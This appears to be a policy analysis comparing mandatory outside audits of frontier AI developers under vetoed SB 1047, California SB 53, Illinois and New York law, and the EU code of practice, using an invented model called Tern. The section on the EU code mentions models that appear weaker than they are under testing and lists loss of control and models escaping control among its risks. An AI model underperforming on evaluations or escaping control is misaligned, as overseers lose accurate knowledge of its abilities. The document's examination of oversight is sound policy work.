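The version that reached Newsom, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a new model only if its training exceeded the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that trained an existing covered model further would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could have risen only with inflation.

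Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, explains that the price test was meant to leave out small companies. As computing got cheaper, it would also have left out some large models. Tern, the invented model, took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training Tern then takes

1.2 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 83 million chip-hours

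which costs about $167 million, so the bill covers it. If next year's chip does twice the work for the same rent, the cost falls to $83 million and an identical model escapes. The 2023 order would have covered both, because it had no price test.

The bill applied to any company or other private body that trained such a model, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, complained to Wiener that the bill covered even developers that did no business in California.

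### What the auditor had to check

Section 22603 of the bill listed the developer's duties, and its subdivision (e) required an annual audit of whether the developer had met them.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed protections against hackers, a way to shut the model down, and a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to explain how the company would test for the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and take reasonable care over its safeguards. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

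The protocol also had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. This would have helped auditors by leaving less room for the vague promises that Homewood and colleagues found in voluntary policies.

From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to "retain a third-party auditor" every year. The developer would have chosen the auditor and, presumably, paid for the audit. The bill did not define "third-party" or require auditors to hold a licence. Auditors would have had to follow best practices for auditors, along with regulations that the Government Operations Agency would write to protect the integrity and independence of audits. Those regulations were not due until 1 January 2027, so auditors might have had only best practices to follow in the first year.

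The bill would have entitled the auditor to unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. It would have required a report, signed by the lead auditor, that assessed in detail what the developer had done to comply, identified any violations and recommended ways to improve compliance. The report would also have assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had any real power.

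The developer would then have had to publish the report and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. The developer could have redacted passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have asked for the full text, which the developer would have had to keep until five years after it withdrew the model.

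SB 1047 would have required a compliance audit. The audit clause didn't require the auditor to run the model, and her right to "materials" may not have included access to it. But some of the duties she had to check were broad. To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, she would have had to judge whether its tests were any good, as well as check that it had run the tests it promised. She might well have wanted to repeat a test. She could have learned how from the company's records, but the company could have argued that it didn't have to give her access to the model.

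### What could follow from a bad report

A developer would not have had to accept the auditor's recommendations. If the report revealed a violation, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to comply. The court could have fined a developer for breaking section 22603 only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation, or about $17 million for Tern, and 30% for later violations.

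According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a court could also have fined an auditor $50,000 for lying in a report or knowingly breaking the audit rules. The bill itself also covered reckless violations and capped the total for related violations at $10 million. An auditor who did careless work in good faith would probably not have been fined. The $50,000 fine seems small beside what a large developer might pay for an annual audit, so honest auditing would have depended heavily on the state's rules about independence.

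Because of a drafting mistake, the penalty clause cited the paragraph on publishing the report instead of the ban on misrepresentation. A dishonest auditor would probably still have been liable, because the same clause penalised intentional violations of the other audit provisions.

### Tern's audit in 2026

Suppose Newsom had signed the bill, and Tern's makers train the model from June to September 2026 and launch it on 10 November.

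In May the company publishes its protocol with some passages blacked out. In its old policy, it promised not to release a model that gave novices "substantial" help towards a biological weapon. Now it has to define "substantial" in a way that an outsider can check, so it sets a maximum difference between the grades of volunteers who use Tern and those who use a search engine. Under Commerce's proposed rule, an official would have had to ask the company what the word meant.

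The biologists run their trial in October, and the company launches Tern as planned. By 10 December, the company has to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement includes the outcome of the company's assessment, a description of how the officer verified compliance, and an estimate of the risk that the protocol won't be enough to prevent a critical harm.

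The bill required an annual audit but not one before a launch, so the company has its auditor start in late November. She compares the protocol with the test records and finds that the biologists tested a version six weeks older than the one on sale, although the protocol called for the final version. She includes this in her report, along with her finding that the manager in charge of the protocol knew about it and had no authority to delay the launch.

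The auditor may still miss the earlier trial that went worse. The bill required the company to record the tests "used in the assessment", and the company could say that it hadn't used that trial. A good auditor would ask for every trial, but she would have to know to ask. She also doesn't discover that Tern can troubleshoot virology experiments better than most graduate students, because the protocol didn't include a test for this and she isn't a virologist.

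The company publishes the report in February, since the bill set no deadline. It blacks out the details of the virus but has no good reason to hide that it tested the wrong version. Customers learn this three months after launch. The Attorney General requests the full report and could ask a court to make the company test the current version.

Under the 2023 order, even the Commerce Department might never have learned of the mistake. The table compares the two schemes, using Commerce's proposed rule for the federal one.

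| Information | 2023 order | SB 1047: the public | SB 1047: the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | To Commerce, in confidence | Only what the published audit report included | Outcome of the developer's assessment |
| The developer's safety protocol | No duty to write one | Redacted copy | Full copy on request |
| An outsider's findings on compliance | None | Redacted report | Full report on request |
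| Incidents such as stolen model weights | No separate duty to report | No duty to publish | Report within 72 hours |
| Location and capacity of large computing clusters | To Commerce, in confidence | Nothing | Nothing |

The statement of compliance submitted to the Attorney General might also have become public. The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public-records law but did not mention the statement, so a journalist could have requested it and the state would have needed some other ground to refuse.

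### How the audit became compulsory

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and its early versions left audits largely to the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the text of 20 March, describes audits that companies would conduct "as appropriate". A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would set up a scheme under which third parties "may be accredited" to certify that developers followed its standards. A developer could also avoid most of the safety duties by declaring, before training began, that its model would have no dangerous abilities.

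The California Chamber of Commerce thought this exemption was unworkable, because a company can't test a model before it exists. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected for a different reason. It saw little sense in a law about the risks of very large models that fully exempted some of them. In June it proposed removing the exemption and making outside audits mandatory. Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), sets out the amendments. From 1 January 2028, developers would need a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before they could use or release a covered model. The analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

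This was the strictest version of the audit. If its certificate rule had already applied in 2026, Tern's makers would have needed the auditor's approval to launch in November, and they would have learned of her discovery about the older version while they could still rerun the test. The rule would also have let a private firm delay a product worth billions of dollars, which is a good reason for the state to accredit the firm first.

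By 2 August, when Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener, the bill required developers to "retain a third-party auditor". The final version dropped the certificate and the accreditation, and it started audits two years earlier than the June version. The earlier date was perhaps easier to accept once an audit could no longer block a release.

Other changes in August answered complaints from the industry. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) had offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of amendments. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which it feared would impose rigid rules on a field with no established best practices. It also wanted developers to publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division, and it wanted criminal penalties removed. The legislature made all three changes, although developers still had to send a redacted protocol to the Attorney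 General. It also gave some of the Division's powers to the Government Operations Agency, including the power to write binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic had not asked for.

### The arguments about auditing

Andreessen Horowitz argued that both auditors and companies would struggle because there were no standard measures of AI safety. Others made the same point about the bill as a whole. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from two technology trade associations, said the bill wrongly assumed that standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped" and that the bill relied on NIST guidance that did not yet exist.

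Supporters disputed this. SafeSecureAI's *Setting the Record Straight*, on a website used to campaign for the bill, pointed out that developers would not have had to follow NIST's guidance and that NIST had published some in July. It added that many leading developers had already agreed to such testing in their commitments to the White House. In an earlier reply to Lofgren, posted on 11 August, SafeSecureAI (2024) noted that NIST already recommended testing whether models could help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

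The supporters were right that the bill only required developers to "consider" the guidance, but it required the state's binding rules for auditors to be consistent with whatever NIST issued. NIST never finalized its draft guidance on misuse, so California's agency would have had to write many of the auditors' rules itself.

An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI safety to see that a developer tested the wrong version of its model. Judging whether the developer took reasonable care is much harder, and two competent auditors could have disagreed about whether a trial with forty volunteers was enough. The bill offered some guidance by listing factors for courts to consider, such as how closely the developer had followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar companies. Auditors could at least have made that comparison, because the bill required every developer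 to publish a redacted protocol.

In its second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the auditors' task of measuring "reasonable care", together with the state's power to bind them, might let officials enforce their own ideas of safety before any harm had occurred. Anthropic did not expect this to happen, but the ambiguous wording worried it. It thought the scheme could produce clear standards and a working market for audits if done well, but could distract auditors from the main safety questions if done badly. Even so, it named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation flexible while the technology was changing quickly.

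Few people could have done the work, and the final bill gave them about fifteen months to prepare, which seems short for a first audit of biological testing and computer security at a frontier developer. Agreed standards were also scarce, and they remained so after the bill. In August 2026 BSA, a software trade group, still called a Californian framework for independent AI verifiers premature, although the bill it was discussing would not have required any company to hire one.

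Critics also worried about cost. Andreessen Horowitz said that an audit might seem simple to a large company but would substantially burden a start-up, and that some start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train their models. The Assembly's privacy committee had already argued in June that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing. The committee's argument was stronger, because raising $100 million is different from spending that much on one training run, and a company that can afford such a run can probably afford an auditor. Andreessen Horowitz was more persuasive about businesses that modify other companies' models, since the text it read set no minimum cost for them. The final bill largely resolved that objection by setting a $10 million minimum.

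Andreessen Horowitz warned that a rival could obtain confidential material from the reports with a simple public-records request. The final bill blocked such requests and let companies redact trade secrets. The developer would have decided first what to redact, but a company that hid an embarrassing finding would have risked the Attorney General asking for the full report and comparing it with the redacted version.

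### Where the developers stood

Anthropic never quite endorsed the bill. In a July letter, it said it did not support the bill as written. In August, it wrote that the benefits of the amended version "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. It thought a company like itself could manage the burden. It also saw a benefit in requiring developers to be honest about their safety protocols and test results, since nothing at the time stopped them from making misleading statements about either.

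OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated the same day. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers concerned national security and federal agencies had the expertise. It also feared that engineers and companies would leave California. The letter did not mention audits. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to having state bodies enforce safety protocols.

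Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, supported the bill. So did some smaller AI companies, including Elicit, which makes a research assistant. Almost all of the industry's trade associations and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed it after the August amendments, though they welcomed the new public reporting requirements as a way to make frontier models and their risks more transparent.

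### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Newsom had until the end of September to decide.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered how people used a model, for example to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data, instead of applying strict standards to even basic uses of large models. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

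Newsom's veto message never mentioned auditing. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should leave the matter to Washington. He might still have vetoed a bill with the same audit and a better definition of the models it covered. But his objection to the definition did apply to the audit, because a small model trained on virus data could have been more dangerous than Tern without requiring an audit under the bill.

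Newsom argued for waiting partly because the US AI Safety Institute at NIST was developing guidance on national security risks. Four months later, Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST was writing that guidance.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new approach to frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Wiener drew on the group's work for his next bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it now said had plagued SB 1047.

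## Does any US law now require an outside audit?

An Illinois law will require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026.

At the time, no other state required frontier developers to have an outside audit, and neither did federal law. Bills in California and New York had included an audit requirement, but both states enacted their frontier AI laws without one. Some narrower audit laws do exist, such as a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

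### Which companies Illinois covers, and from when

A company needs an auditor if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's current law uses the same thresholds. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* listed five companies above them in 2025: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

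SB 1047 based its coverage on the cost of training instead of revenue, so it would have covered Tern's makers. The Illinois audit requirement would not cover them if they had yet to sell much, however dangerous Tern was. But a company with large sales stays covered by the Illinois law even if computing gets cheaper.

Under the Act, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, naming their owners and contacts, from 1 January 2027. Their duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. Law firms' summaries disagree about when the Act starts. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 for the whole Act, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, with audits and some other duties following a year later.

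A company that qualifies later gets 90 days to hire an auditor. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. This section requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

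Section 10 also requires a developer to provide a transparency report with each new model and, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the audit does not cover it.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff in charge, and disclose the audit methods and any conflicts of interest.

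Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so the auditor has to compare what the company tells the public with what it knows. METR did something similar when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. This part of the auditor's work could be difficult, since careful people could disagree about whether the wording of the public version was materially misleading.

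### How independent the auditor is

The developer chooses the auditor and can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the findings. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These rules stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns or paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The Act also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer, and no penalty for an auditor who lies. SB 1047 would have fined auditors who lied.

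The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make her read them on its premises, restrict her notes and copies, and require confidentiality. As with SB 1047, "materials" may not include the model itself, so she may be unable to repeat a test.

### Who can read the report

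Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

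DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Officials can request the report "with redactions", but the developer is already required to send them that version. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have asked for the full report.

The Illinois law exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. Without an unredacted copy, officials can't tell whether a blacked-out passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Cooley warns that regulators and opponents in court could use an auditor's findings as evidence, which gives developers a reason to redact heavily.

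### What the audit would find at Tern

Suppose the company that makes Tern has enough revenue to qualify, trains the model in the summer of 2028 and launches it on 10 November. Its biologists again test a version six weeks older than the one on sale. The auditor starts in late November and delivers her report on 15 January 2029, so the company must publish it by 14 February.

If the company promised in its framework to test the final version, she can report a material deviation. The Attorney General can then seek a fine of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, or up to $3 million for a repeat. This is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, which allowed such fines only after harm or an imminent threat. But $1 million is about 0.6% of the $167 million that Tern cost to train.

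If the framework didn't specify which version of the model to test, the company hasn't broken any promise. Under SB 1047, the auditor could still have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Illinois Act doesn't require reasonable care or forbid the release of a dangerous model. The company can even weaken its framework if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would see the change, but the Act doesn't require her to assess whether the new framework is good enough.

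The audit is also yearly and not tied to any launch. If the company held its audit each spring, the auditor might not look at Tern's tests until six months after the public began using the model.

### How California dropped its audit

Wiener's SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, but he agreed to add one. In its analysis of 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) supported outside audits on the grounds that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that there were few auditors, but thought the state should help to create a market for them. Audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

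Under the California bill, the auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to assess. The Illinois law doesn't explicitly require auditors to report unclear provisions, which is a weakness because vague commitments are easier to meet. The auditor would also have sent a summary directly to California's Attorney General, so the developer could not have edited it first. The public would have seen less than in Illinois, since the bill exempted these summaries from public-records requests.

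The requirement was gone by 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* linked its removal to that day's amendments. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

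It is harder to establish who wanted the audits removed. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who was involved in particular edits, his staff said they couldn't answer. The shortage of auditors and standards was a common objection at the time, but it doesn't fully explain the removal, because the 2030 start date was meant to address it.

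Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. With each new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none can say so and still comply. The Illinois law has the same wording.

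The July version would have required more informative disclosures. Developers would have had to publish how much access each outside assessor had before release, whether the assessor was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on its work or on what it could disclose. These details would have let readers tell a serious outside test from a token one. Losing these disclosures arguably mattered more in the short run than losing an audit that was more than four years away.

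### What happened in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost an audit requirement, though it is less clear when. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. A month later, the California committee wrote that third-party audits were "arguably the most significant difference" between RAISE and SB 53. But the committee cited an earlier print of the bill, so the version that passed may already have lacked the requirement.

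Cooley confirms that New York's RAISE Act requires no independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the amended law as S.8828 and says it follows the same template as California's. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The legislators' reasons for dropping the audit requirement are unclear, but California's SB 53 had none by then, so bringing New York's law closer to it gave them no reason to keep one.

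### California registers auditors instead

SB 53 was one of several California bills to lose an audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) found in July 2026 that bills on health care and companion chatbots had also lost theirs, although two newer chatbot bills still required yearly audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct an audit and what standards auditors should apply. Four trade groups had called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

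On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that start to fill this gap. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. As introduced in 2025, the bill also required auditors to disclose their procedures and barred them from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it.

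The other law, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, sets criteria for choosing "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with the expertise to judge whether an AI system goes well beyond the legal minimum. The June 2026 version defined an "AI auditor" as a person, partnership, academic institution, non-profit or corporation that conducts a covered audit "on behalf of a third party". This broad definition doesn't mention independence. The same version provided for one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for safety, but failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable.

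Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. An article reproduced by the California State Senate describes California's arrangement as voluntary, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. If California later requires audits of frontier developers, it will already have a list of auditors. Virginia has only told officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would work.

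### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. According to the California committee's summary, the auditor would have access to staff and unredacted records. The auditor would assess whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate.

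The most important addition to the Illinois model is that auditors would judge whether a framework is adequate. In Tern's case, the auditor could have criticised a framework that lacked a commitment to test the final version. A federal centre would license the auditors, receive their findings and refer possible violations to the US Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke their licences, which would give auditors a reason to resist clients who wanted easy reports.

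Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month. He proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic also published a proposal under which evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report and say whether its redactions were appropriate. It suggested paying the evaluators from government or pooled funds to make them less dependent on developers' fees.

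OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill and both of California's 2026 auditing laws. In September it urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Large developers may well prefer one federal system to a different audit in every state. BSA, the software trade group, opposed California's auditing laws partly because it feared that requirements would differ from state to state.

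### Could the federal government block the Illinois audit?

Congress could override the Illinois law with a federal one, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Illinois audit requirement stands unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or Illinois changes it.

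A challenger could argue in court that Illinois is regulating work that companies do in other states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. A challenger could also argue that making a company publish an audit report violates its freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Illinois. The argument is stronger against publication than against the audit itself, so a court might strike down the public report but uphold the audit.

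At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. The Illinois law lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state designates it as a substitute. The substitute must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The Obernolte and Trahan draft might qualify, but the voluntary reviews under the 2026 order would not.

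### The 2023 order and the state laws compared

The table applies the five questions from the first section to the 2023 order, the vetoed SB 1047 and the three state laws. Under all of them, developers run or arrange their own safety tests, and an auditor only checks compliance. The fines are for breaking the law, and only SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model because it was too dangerous.

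| Question | 2023 order (revoked) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks? | Developer; no auditor | Developer; yearly outside auditor | Developer; no auditor | Developer; no auditor | Developer; yearly outside auditor from 2028 |
| Who chooses the outsider? | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, under state rules on independence | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, but neither may have a financial interest in the other |
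| What access does the outsider get? | Whatever the developer allows | Unredacted materials needed for the audit | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer allows | Unredacted materials reasonably needed for the audit |
| Who sees the result? | Commerce Department, in confidence | Public: redacted audit report. Attorney General: full report on request | Public: developer's own summaries | Public: developer's own reports | Public and state officials: redacted audit report |
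| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing specified | Court order to comply; fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

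## What outside evaluation does the EU code of practice require?

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models before release. These evaluators test only the model, unlike an Illinois auditor, who will check the company's conduct and may never run the model. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can skip the outside test if its model is no riskier than an earlier one or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Separately, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can test models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

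### A binding law and a voluntary code

The AI Act is an EU law that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts extra duties on companies, including American ones, that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU. Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

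The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 2023 order's threshold. Training Tern, the invented model, took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the Act's threshold.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing.

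The code is one way to show compliance with these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. But in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues warn that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

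So a developer could decline to sign the code, test its models using only its own staff, and argue that it had met Article 55. The European Commission might not accept this. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes outside evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risk "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b). That paragraph requires developers to assess and reduce the risks but doesn't specify who should do the work. The Commission's best argument is probably that a company can't assess some risks properly without outside expertise.

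### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

In Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories must look for other systemic risks as well as the four that the code requires all of them to consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

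The outside tests are part of a full risk assessment, which the signatory must finish before putting the model on the market. It must reassess the model later if, for example, the model gains new abilities, but it needn't repeat work that is still valid.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they see. None of these conditions requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, which chooses them and presumably pays them.

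Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should, where appropriate, be able to see the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer must provide enough computing power and engineering help to find faults that make the model look weaker than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

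The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Although this is only an example, evaluators can cite it when a developer offers them a week. The rest depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the developer is the first to interpret. The developer may also restrict access to keep insiders from stealing the model.

The code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards (Samwald et al.). They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This protects publication better than the terms of METR's study of Anthropic, which let the company remove any non-public information.

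### What the developer sends to the AI Office

For each new model, the signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can read the samples to see, for instance, whether a model failed a task or refused to try.

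The developer must also explain why it chose its evaluators and describe the access and resources it gave them. It can instead have the evaluators send the access information directly to the AI Office. It must include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. If the developer used no outside evaluators, it must justify that.

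The AI Office gets the Model Report by launch day, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter version in the meantime. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Under the code, an outside evaluator can't stop a release. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold the model back or make it safer, which the 2023 order did not require.

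The code doesn't require a compliance audit. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether its safety framework is good enough and whether it has followed the framework, but its own staff can do this. The code calls for outside auditors only "as appropriate".

### How a signatory can avoid an outside test

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model qualifies only if the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, though the signatory can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new one materially more dangerous.

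The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In the second case, it may never have had an outside test. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model will usually be one of the developer's own, because using anyone else's would require access to the weights.

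This exemption is sensible for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is of little use for a new frontier model, which by late 2026 would easily outscore anything from before July 2025. Its weak point may be that the text appears to let a model that used the exemption serve as the reference for the next one. Five models in a row could each make a minor gain, and the last could be much more capable than the only one that outsiders had tested.

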